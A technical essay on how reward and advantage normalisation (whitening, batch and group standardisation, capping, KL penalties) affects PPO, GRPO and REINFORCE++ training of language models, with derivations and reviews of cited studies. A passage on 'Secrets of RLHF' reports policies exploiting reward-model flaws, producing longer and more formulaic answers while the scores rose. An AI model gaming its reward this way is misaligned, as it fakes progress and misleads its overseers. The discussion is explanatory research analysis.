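*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, for verifiable rewards of 0 or 1. The divergence is about $1/(2\beta^2)$ if the reward is standardised and $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ if it is left raw, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the raw reward, the divergence grows with the square of the reward's standard deviation. The approximation only works when $\beta$ is large compared with that standard deviation. For a standardised reward with $p=0.5$, the exact divergence is $\log\cosh(1/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.05$ this is 19.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), while the approximation gives 200. Dividing the reward by 4 reduces the exact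 divergence to 4.3 nats.

Unlike a fixed KL coefficient, the adaptive coefficient $\beta$ in OpenAI's 2019 code partly corrects for a badly chosen reward scale. It rises when the policy's KL divergence exceeds a target of 6 nats and falls when the divergence is below the target. But it can change by only about 20% per 10,000 steps, so compensating for a fourfold change in the score takes roughly 70,000 steps.

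### One scale for the whole run

The simplest way to control the unit is to measure it before training. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code samples answers from the pre-trained model, scores them, and computes their mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. From then on it replaces each score by

$$\frac{R-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

The code does this both before and after training the reward model. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition, except that the samples come from the policy just before PPO. The two constants then stay fixed, so throughout the run the KL coefficient is the penalty for one nat of drift, measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores.

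Subtracting a mean without dividing does not have this effect. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) shifted their reward models so that human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average, without changing the spread. On validation data, their reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. They used $\beta=0.05$ for all three, or 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 after dividing by those standard deviations. If the rewards for the policies' own answers had similar spreads, the penalty on the middle model was about 40% stronger than on the largest, which slightly complicates their comparison of model sizes.

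The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the reward scale. OpenAI's 2019 code gave a reward of −1 to answers without a full stop in the right place, which is one standard deviation below average once scores are normalised. Huang and colleagues also gave −1 to summaries with no end marker. But their paper shows two finished summaries, written by a model before PPO, that their largest reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0, so both would have received a higher reward if they had never ended.

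### Whitening the rewards in each batch

Ziegler and colleagues' code also whitens the token rewards in every minibatch. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the token rewards, KL penalties included, standardises them and then adds the mean back:

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu=\frac{r_t}{\sigma}+\mu\Big(1-\frac1\sigma\Big)$$

In a Hugging Face example, nine rewards range from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. After whitening with `shift_mean=False`, which restores the mean to 1.6, they range from 0.05 to 3.15.

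As the right-hand side shows, whitening multiplies every token's reward by $1/\sigma$, which preserves the balance between score and penalty. It also adds the same constant, $b=\mu(1-1/\sigma)$, to every token, so longer answers receive it more times.

Suppose that all the answers in a batch have 25 tokens, half of them score 1 and half score 3, and the KL penalty is negligible. Most token rewards are then 0. The mean is $2/25=0.08$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5/25-0.08^2}=0.44$, so whitening multiplies each reward by 2.27 and then subtracts 0.10. On the original scale, this subtraction lowers the total reward by $0.08\times(1-0.44)\approx0.045$ points per token. An answer that is ten tokens longer therefore has to score 0.45 points higher to get the same total reward.

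Token rewards usually have a standard deviation below 1 because so many of them are close to 0. The constant then has the opposite sign to the mean. If the mean is positive, the constant lowers every token's reward and favours short answers, and if the mean is negative, it favours long ones. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary and shouldn't affect training, but here it affects answer length. Leaving the mean out instead of restoring it doesn't help, because the constant is then $-\mu/\sigma$. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids adding a constant.

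A blog post, *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, argues that whitening rewards is unnecessary. If rewards change from $r_t$ to $wr_t+b$, the value function can learn to predict the new sums of rewards, and the advantages are then multiplied by $w$. Standardising the advantages removes $w$ from the policy loss. The post argues similarly that normalising the score alone is unnecessary if the KL coefficient changes to match.

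The argument works if all answers have the same length, or if $b=0$. Otherwise it fails at the points where the policy chooses whether to stop. The post suggests that the value function can roughly predict how many tokens remain, and so how much the constant will add to the total reward. But that prediction is made before the choice and averages over the possible endings. If the policy stops instead of writing ten more tokens, the sum of rewards changes by $10b$, and the advantage includes the difference. This caused no problem in OpenAI's original experiments on style, because every answer was 24 tokens long and the constant added the same $24b$ to each.

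### Summaries with and without whitening

Huang and colleagues tested whitening on a task where length can vary. They reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, using the open Pythia models at the three sizes above. Each model trained on a million summaries, scored by a learned reward model, with AdamW at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. They repeated their main runs with four random seeds and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written references.

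With reward whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose PPO's longer summaries, either because it is biased toward length or because longer summaries cover more of the post. The experiment therefore suggests that whitening affected the length of the summaries more than their quality.

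The constant in the whitening formula could account for this. Huang and colleagues print the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries of two posts from before and after PPO. The largest reward model scored the earlier summaries −3.4 and −4.0 and the later ones 2.9 and 1.3. If whole batches moved in the same way, the mean reward would turn positive during training, and each extra token would then start to reduce the total reward. The explanation also requires that the padding after the end of a summary receives no reward, since otherwise short summaries would receive the constant too. The team did not test the explanation, but a run that divides by $\sigma$ and adds no constant would do so.

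Liu and colleagues avoided whitening for a different reason. They wanted to use the value function after training to guide the model's word choices, but whitening makes the scale of its predictions change from batch to batch. They retrained an earlier sentiment-control system without whitening and with a fixed KL coefficient, and it performed about as well as the original. This is only weak evidence that whitening is unnecessary, because they changed both settings and chose the number of training steps to match the earlier results.

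### Why a running scale helped robots but not a chatbot

Another scheme, from reinforcement learning on simulated robots, keeps a rolling discounted sum of rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of this sum so far. It doesn't subtract the mean, so it doesn't add a constant to each token's reward.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) tested this scheme on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten runs per setting. Rescaling more than doubled the average reward on three of the tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to walk or hop. But multiplying all rewards by a constant worked just as well, so the running statistics had helped only by setting a suitable scale.

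The reward scale mattered even though Hsu and colleagues also standardised the advantages. They hypothesise that it matters through the value function. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to about 100 at their discount factor of 0.99, while a newly initialised value network predicts something near 0. Until the network's predictions approach the actual returns, the rewards dominate the advantages, and standardising cannot correct for a poor baseline. Under Adam, this takes longer for large rewards because a larger error hardly increases the step size. Consistent with this hypothesis, the distributions of the advantages early in training changed most on the three tasks where rescaling helped most. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether a better initialisation would have the same effect.

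Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found no such benefit in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model on 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a learned reward model and a policy learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Training went much the same way whether or not they divided rewards by the running standard deviation.

The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues initialized the value function as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions began on the right scale. Each answer also received a single score instead of a reward at every step. Initializing the value function differently changed early training but not the final result, which suggests that a value function can adjust quickly to scores of this size.

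Their runs also failed for a reason that rescaling the reward could not fix. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly, and its answers grew longer and more predictable. If an answer that exploits these patterns scores five times as high as a good answer, dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change that ratio. In MuJoCo, by contrast, the simulator's reward is the goal itself, so learning to maximise it faster is an improvement.

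### Capping scores and advantages

A cap can reduce the advantage of an exploit, because it doesn't treat all rewards alike. Zheng and colleagues standardised the scores and then limited them to a band:

$$\tilde R=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\,-\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. One of the limits they tried was $\delta=0.3$. If the scores are normally distributed, about 76% of them fall outside this limit, so for most answers the policy learns only whether they scored above or below average.

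Combined with a KL penalty, a cap also limits how far training can usefully move the policy from the reference model. Under the policy that maximises the penalised reward, the odds between two answers differ from the reference model's by a factor of $e^{(\tilde R_1-\tilde R_2)/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.05$, this factor is at most $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Without the cap, the odds of an exploit that scores ten standard deviations above a normal answer could grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ relative to that answer. The drawback is that a good answer and an excellent one receive the same reward if both score above the cap.

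In the experiments, capping the standardised scores made training more stable than with plain PPO. Looser caps let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later, but people did not necessarily judge the answers better. Even with $\delta=0.3$, the warning signs kept rising slowly, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy would eventually collapse into fixed patterns if training continued, so capping seems to have postponed the problem. Of the methods they tested, only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long.

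They also tried capping the advantages after standardising them within each minibatch. A strict cap stabilised training about as well as capping the scores, but it was harder to tune. Score clipping comes before the KL penalty, so the penalty can still grow without limit as the policy drifts from the reference model. Advantages already include the penalty, so capping them can also weaken it for the tokens that have drifted furthest.

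Zheng and colleagues recommend adjusting the rewards and warn against combining several of these methods. In their tests, modifying both the advantages and the value function's loss caused conflicts. Training did converge when they combined reward scaling with a clipped value function, and when they standardised and capped only the rewards and advantages. Their final recipe, PPO-max, trained stably for 10,000 steps. It standardises the scores with a running mean and standard deviation, caps them, and then subtracts the KL penalty. Because the penalty isn't divided by the running standard deviation, its strength on the original reward scale changes whenever that standard deviation does.

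The evidence for these claims is mainly training curves from one model size and a subset of the data, and the researchers stopped many runs before those runs reached their best results. They say they were aiming for stability more than final performance. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that caps delay collapse than that caps produce better answers.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

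More recent work with learned reward models puts less emphasis on whitening token rewards. The PPO code in verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, computes advantages from the unmodified token rewards and standardises only the advantages. It computes the value function's targets before standardising, so they stay in the rewards' original units. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with the PPO implementation in Hugging Face's TRL library, using ready-made reward models. It also singles out advantage whitening, which TRL's developers consider important, and notes that the new algorithm has no obvious equivalent.

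Some researchers still compute normalisation statistics once, before training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes training two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, against several learned reward models. The researchers first ran the initial policy on all the training prompts to measure each reward model's mean and standard deviation, then used these to normalise the rewards during training. They did this to compare the reward models on a common scale. Their algorithm is a relative of PPO without a value function. It samples four answers per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the resulting advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch. They tested KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02.

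In a recipe like this, the effect of the initial normalisation depends on where the KL penalty is applied. If the penalty is part of the reward, normalising the score sets its weight relative to the penalty, and the later division scales both. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, subtracting the group's mean removes $\mu_0$ and dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes $\sigma_0$. The initial normalisation then makes the reward curves easier to compare but does not change the updates.

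## Standardising advantages across a batch

Most PPO implementations also standardise the advantages, just before the clipped objective uses them. For $N$ advantages with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each $A_i$ becomes

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{A_i-\mu}{\sigma+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The $N$ advantages may come from the full batch, which is everything the policy generated in one round of sampling, or from a minibatch, the part of it that goes into one optimiser step. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, for example, sampled 1,024 answers per round and split them into four minibatches of 256. Full-batch statistics would give all four updates the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With minibatch statistics each update has its own, so an answer's advantage depends partly on which other answers landed in its minibatch.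 Mistral AI chose minibatch statistics for its reasoning model, according to *Magistral* (2025).

Write $s_i$ for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. On the first step after sampling, and ignoring $\kappa$, the policy gradient is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\tilde A_i\,s_i=\frac1\sigma\left(\frac1N\sum_i A_i\,s_i-\mu\,\frac1N\sum_i s_i\right)$$

Subtracting the shared mean $\mu$ is a baseline, so it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged if the loss sums over an answer's tokens. If the loss averages over them, as in GRPO, subtracting $\mu$ also influences answer length. Multiplying by $1/\sigma$ scales the advantages of all answers to all prompts equally, so prompts keep their relative weights. GRPO's division by each prompt's own standard deviation would change those weights.

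*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes dividing advantages by their batch standard deviation $\sigma$ as an adaptive learning rate. Under SGD, this changes the learning rate from $\eta$ to $\eta/\sigma$. AdamW cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so with AdamW the division matters only because $\sigma$ differs between batches. The division gives a batch with closely spaced advantages about as much influence as one with widely spaced ones.

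Subtracting the batch mean is most useful when there is no other baseline. Without one, if rewards are 0 and 1, wrong answers have a multiplier of zero and nothing discourages them directly. *GEM* (2025), which introduces training environments for language-model agents, suggests this is why the plain policy gradient learned poorly on some tasks. Standardising over the batch gave wrong answers negative multipliers and worked well across the environments.

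### Why the reward scale drops out

Suppose that a practitioner multiplies every reward by $c>0$ and adds $b$. Without a value function the rewards serve as the advantages. Their mean becomes $c\mu+b$ and their standard deviation $c\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(c\,r_i+b)-(c\mu+b)}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If advantages are standardised across a batch, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant leaves the policy loss unchanged, whichever optimiser is used. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of four values, $(0,0,\epsilon,2\epsilon)$. However small $\epsilon$ is, they standardise to −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, the same as $(0,0,1,2)$. In PPO, the loss is unchanged once the value function has adjusted to the new rewards.

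The constant $\kappa$ breaks the invariance slightly, much as $\delta$ does in AdamW, but the effect is noticeable only if the advantages' spread is nearly as small as $\kappa$. A KL penalty inside the reward also breaks the invariance if $c$ multiplies the score but not the penalty.

A separate KL loss causes a different problem. The reward scale still cancels, but $\sigma$ divides only the policy gradient, so the KL coefficient relative to the raw advantages is $\beta\sigma$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 when half the answers are correct to 0.22 when 95% are, so the penalty loses more than half its strength even though $\beta$ is fixed. Similar unequal scaling has misled researchers before. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* examines an earlier algorithm whose code normalised some terms of the gradient but not others, a detail that was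 missing from the published description but crucial to the reported gains.

Standardising advantages also removes information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes runs trained only on wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Standardising would have set every advantage to zero, so the researchers switched it off.

A subtler problem arises when the policy is nearly perfect. If a share $p$ of all answers is correct, a wrong answer's standardised advantage is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is −1 at 50%, −3 at 90% and about −10 at 99%. Qi and colleagues argue that updates should fade as the policy approaches the optimum, but dividing by a shrinking $\sigma$ amplifies the remaining noise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a value function and verifiable rewards, on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. Standardised advantages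 kept growing during the run, while raw ones stayed small. The model trained with raw advantages reached a similar training reward and did better on unseen problems. On a set of about 40,000 problems, which the model had not mastered by the end of training, dropping the standardisation helped only modestly.

Standardised advantages never become small, so *Muesli* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning for games, relies on a falling learning rate to shrink the updates. Anyone using AdamW may need a falling learning rate even with raw advantages, since AdamW undoes much of the effect of a slow decline in their size.

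### An easy prompt and a hard one

A batch mean is a poor baseline when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a learned reward model scores four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one. The mean score is 3.3 for the easy prompt and 0.7 for the hard one, so the batch mean is 2.0.

| Prompt | Score | Minus the batch mean, over the batch's standard deviation | Minus the prompt's mean, over the batch's standard deviation |
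|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 0.74 | −0.85 |
| Easy | 3.2 | 0.89 | −0.28 |
| Easy | 3.4 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Easy | 3.6 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| Hard | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.70 |
| Hard | 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.57 |
| Hard | 0.9 | −0.82 | 0.57 |
| Hard | 1.3 | −0.52 | 1.70 |

With the batch mean, the update encourages the worst answer to the easy prompt and discourages the best answer to the hard one. The expected gradient is still correct, because the offset is the same for all answers to a prompt. *SeeUPO* (2026), which presents a training method for multi-turn agents, similarly defends batch statistics on the grounds that constants that don't depend on the new policy can't change which policy is best. But the offset does not cancel over four samples. The easy prompt's advantages average 0.96 and differ from that average by at most 0.22, so the offset accounts for 97% of their sum of squares, and most of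 what the policy receives from this prompt is noise.

Subtracting each prompt's mean first removes the offset, as the last column shows. Dividing by one shared standard deviation then preserves the difference in spread between the prompts, so the hard prompt's advantages are twice as far apart, just as its scores are. SeeUPO's code combines these two steps.

Implementations differ in which standard deviation they use. The last column divides by the standard deviation of the centred scores, 0.35. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, uses the standard deviation of all the raw rewards in the batch, which is 1.35 here because it includes the gap between the two prompts. Its advantages would be 3.8 times smaller, but AdamW mostly cancels this difference if the mix of prompts stays the same from batch to batch.

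With rewards of 0 and 1, the problem of a whole group sharing a sign arises only when all its rewards are equal. The batch mean lies between 0 and 1, so correct answers get positive advantages and wrong answers get negative ones. A per-prompt mean would set every advantage in an all-correct or all-wrong group to zero, but with a batch mean these responses get the same advantages as others in the batch with the same reward.

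PPO's value function already predicts a different reward for each prompt, so the mean advantage $\mu$ is small even before standardisation. Subtracting it can still do some harm because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a positive advantage smaller than $\mu$ becomes negative.

### Estimating the statistics from the answers they rescale

So far $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have been fixed numbers, but in practice they are computed from the same rewards they rescale. *ResT* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, compares the two cases. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy, the expected gradient is exactly the true one divided by $\sigma$. With sample estimates, each answer's term depends on all the others, which introduces a bias that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

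The bias arises because an extreme reward inflates the standard deviation that divides it. No standardised value among $N$ can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 2.6 for 8 answers, 16 for 256 and 32 for 1,024. Two answers with different rewards always get 1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by 10.

The estimates are also noisy. If rewards are normally distributed, the typical error in $\sigma$ is about 25% with 8 samples, 4% with 256 and 2% with 1,024. The noise is worse when successes are rare. If 1% of answers are correct, a minibatch of 256 typically contains one to four correct answers, and each gets an advantage of 16 if it is the only one but 7.9 if there are four. About one minibatch in 13 contains no correct answers and provides no learning signal. A batch of 1,024 typically contains 7 to 13 correct answers, with advantages between 12 and 8.8. Splitting a batch into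 minibatches before standardising therefore adds noise that full-batch statistics would avoid without requiring more samples.

To keep small batches usable, *Muesli* describes estimating the spread of the advantages with a moving average over many batches. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* instead proposes limiting the standard deviation, so that a poor estimate cannot magnify the advantages too much.

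### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method built around batch statistics. REINFORCE is the traditional name for the plain policy gradient. This version keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no value function, and it has two variants.

The basic variant can work with a single answer per prompt. The advantage of token $t$ is the answer's reward minus the KL penalties from that token to the end:

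$$A_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

The method then standardises these advantages over the full batch, typically 1,024 answers or more. The penalty is part of the advantage, so standardising divides both the penalty and the reward by $\sigma$.

REINFORCE++ with baseline samples several answers per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and then standardises over the batch. If all groups are the same size, the centred rewards average zero, so standardising only divides them by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$. This variant uses a separate KL loss, half the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. When the answers come from the current policy, the expected gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the KL divergence. The KL loss is not divided by $\sigma$, so its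 strength relative to the raw rewards changes with $\sigma$.

Hu and colleagues recommend the version with a baseline for reasoning and tool use, and say that the basic version works best with symmetric rewards such as −1 and 1. The KL penalty could explain this, because moving from rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, which halves the penalty's relative weight. The standardisation can't explain it, because it maps both pairs of rewards to the same advantages.

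Their case against GRPO rests on a theorem. They model the rewards for one prompt as a true baseline plus independent normal errors $\epsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and write $D$ for the standard deviation of $N$ sampled rewards. An answer with a larger error makes its own denominator larger:

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2\mid\epsilon_i]=\frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon_i^2$$

The standardised advantage is therefore not proportional to $\epsilon_i$ on average, and the paper calls the estimator biased. As $N$ grows, $D$ approaches the constant $\sigma$, so the paper favours computing the statistics from 1,024 answers rather than 4 or 8.

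The effect is modest. By this formula, relative to an answer near the mean, an answer two standard deviations away has its advantage shrunk by about 20% in a group of 8 and by 0.2% in a batch of 1,024. The theorem covers only one prompt. In a batch of many prompts, the basic variant subtracts the average over all of them, and the resulting offset remains however large the batch is. The easy prompt's worst answer is 0.3 points below its prompt's mean, yet its standardised advantage is +0.74. By the theorem's definition of bias, which is failing to recover an answer's true advantage, the basic variant can be far more biased than GRPO. The argument supports a shared standard deviation, and so the variant with a baseline, but it gives no reason to prefer a shared mean.

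When a group's rewards are nearly equal, the danger is that GRPO gives trivial differences in score as much weight as important ones. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantages "explode" in this case, but advantages in a group of 8 can't exceed 2.6, and the limit for a batch of 1,024 is much higher.

The team tested the basic variant with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts and measured its chat quality on a set of difficult requests.

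| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO (leave-one-out baseline) | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax (baseline from the policy's most likely answer) | 1, plus 1 for the baseline | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied on final scores, which suggests that one answer per prompt can be enough for general chat. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose faster during training. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model, but the final scores don't support that interpretation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of batch statistics, because the two methods differ in the number of answers per prompt and in where they apply the KL penalty.

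Hu and colleagues cite *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as independent support for batch statistics, but Hu is a co-author of that paper. They also cite *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided advantages by the batch's standard deviation, by each prompt's, or not at all, and chose the batch version as marginally better. They subtracted each prompt's own mean in all three cases, so their result is not evidence for or against the basic variant.

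### How often whole groups share a sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to add useful words to both queries and documents. The reward was an automatically computed measure of ranking quality, graded from 0 to 1 rather than simply right or wrong. With basic batch standardisation, the offset from the batch mean gave all the advantages in a group the same sign in 63.9% of groups when the search engine matched words, and in 84.4% when it compared numerical representations of meaning. Subtracting each group's own mean prevents this, except in groups whose rewards are all equal, where every advantage is zero.

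The researchers blame differences in difficulty between queries, but their measurements suggest a second cause. In at least 94% of groups, the spread of rewards was below a small threshold. Most batches contained many irrelevant documents, and rewording one of those rarely changes the ranking. The model can learn almost nothing from comparing answers in such a group, but subtracting the batch mean gives them all nearly the same advantage, positive or negative. The percentages would probably be lower on tasks where answers to the same prompt differ more.

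Training with batch standardisation achieved little. In semantic search, it lowered the model's score on a medical collection from the 0.371 it had before training. The study's preferred method, which subtracts the group's mean without dividing, reached 0.384. But it also cut the weight of relevant documents to a fifth and of irrelevant ones to a tenth, and without these weights it performed poorly too. The gap in scores is therefore weaker evidence against a batch mean than the count of signs. The study is not evidence against REINFORCE++ with baseline, whose advantages differ from those of simple group centring only by a factor shared across the batch.

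## Standardising within the answers to one prompt

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in its group, so prompts in the same batch get different multipliers. When rewards are 0 or 1, these multipliers can be calculated exactly with simple algebra.

### The update for right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ answers to a prompt are correct. The group's mean reward is $k/G$ and its standard deviation is

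$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

After standardisation each correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong answer has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the mean gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ for the mean over the wrong ones. On the first step after sampling, with the KL penalty set aside, the prompt contributes

$$\frac1G\left(k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

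Both terms on the left contain the factor $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is $\sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. So a prompt's contribution still depends on $\sigma$ after the division, but linearly rather than quadratically.

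The table shows both versions for groups of eight. Each pair of advantages lists the value for a correct answer first, then the value for a wrong one.

| Correct answers | σ (with division) | σ² (without) | Advantages with division | Advantages without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.875, −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.125, −0.875 |

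Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split groups. Without the division, the coefficient of a 4–4 group is 2.3 times that of a 7–1 group. With it, the ratio is 1.5, and the average size of an advantage, ignoring signs, is 1 in the 4–4 group and 0.66 in the 7–1 group. Descriptions of GRPO often get this wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a 7–1 split as its example and states that prompts with lopsided groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones. In that split, only the one answer that differs from the other seven gets a larger advantage.

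Bay and Yearick also describe σ as the size of the update. That is exact in their one-parameter example, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a large model, the length of this difference depends on $k$. Suppose the eight answers' gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions. The length of the difference is then proportional to $\sqrt{1/k+1/(G-k)}$, which is 1.07 for a 1–7 split and 0.71 for a 4–4 split. Multiplying by σ gives 0.35 in both cases, so every group with at least one right and one wrong answer moves the parameters equally far. Most of that movement is noise from the particular answers sampled. σ still scales the part of the update along any direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general.

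### A different objective

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the mean gradients over all possible correct and wrong answers. The policy gradient formula gives $\nabla p=p\,s_+$. Since the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero, $p\,s_++(1-p)\,s_-=0$, and combining the two equations gives

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(s_+-s_-)$$

In a very large group σ² approaches $p(1-p)$, so the update without the division approaches $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With the division it approaches

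$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(s_+-s_-)=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

With large groups, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts rather than on the average success rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive this for training without ratio clipping or a KL penalty. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches nearly the same result from the general principle that choosing how to compute the advantage amounts to choosing an increasing function of $p$ to maximise. For the plain policy gradient, that function is $p$ itself.

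GRPO weights a small gain in success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 at $p=0.5$, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. Going from 0% to 10% counts for 3.2 times as much as going from 45% to 55%. Average accuracy and the arcsine objective are both highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one parameter change would raise a prompt from 1% to 6%, and another would raise a different prompt from 50% to 60%. The second adds twice as much to average accuracy, but the first adds more to the arcsine objective (0.29 versus 0.20).

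Statisticians have long used the arcsine formula to make the standard deviation of a sample proportion nearly independent of the true proportion $p$. The share $k/G$ of correct answers in a sample of $G$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$. After the transformation $2\arcsin\sqrt{k/G}$, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt G$ for every $p$ that isn't too close to 0 or 1. The equal update lengths in the example above come from the same property. GRPO equalises the noise between prompts, but in doing so it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard ones.

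Groups in real training are small enough to limit the effect. With $G=8$, any nonzero σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by σ can change the relative weight of two prompts in a batch by a factor of at most about 1.5, as Ge and colleagues point out. With 64 answers, the number DeepSeek first used, the maximum factor is 4.

The average effect is smaller still. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The others usually contain one, which gives σ = 0.33 instead of the true 0.22. Averaged over many groups, the division raises this prompt's coefficient 1.33 times as much as that of a prompt at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the large-group limit. Bay and Yearick calculate that for the average update to reach 95% of the large-group limit, a group must have 11 answers at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Results about the arcsine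 objective therefore describe runs with large groups better than typical runs with eight answers per prompt.

### The difficulty-bias objection

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the group's standard deviation because it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias" and contrast it with dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation, which scales all questions by the same factor. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

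GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its length, and Dr. GRPO removes this step too. Dividing by length gives each token in a long wrong answer a smaller penalty, so wrong answers can grow longer during training. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO as published therefore tests both changes at once.

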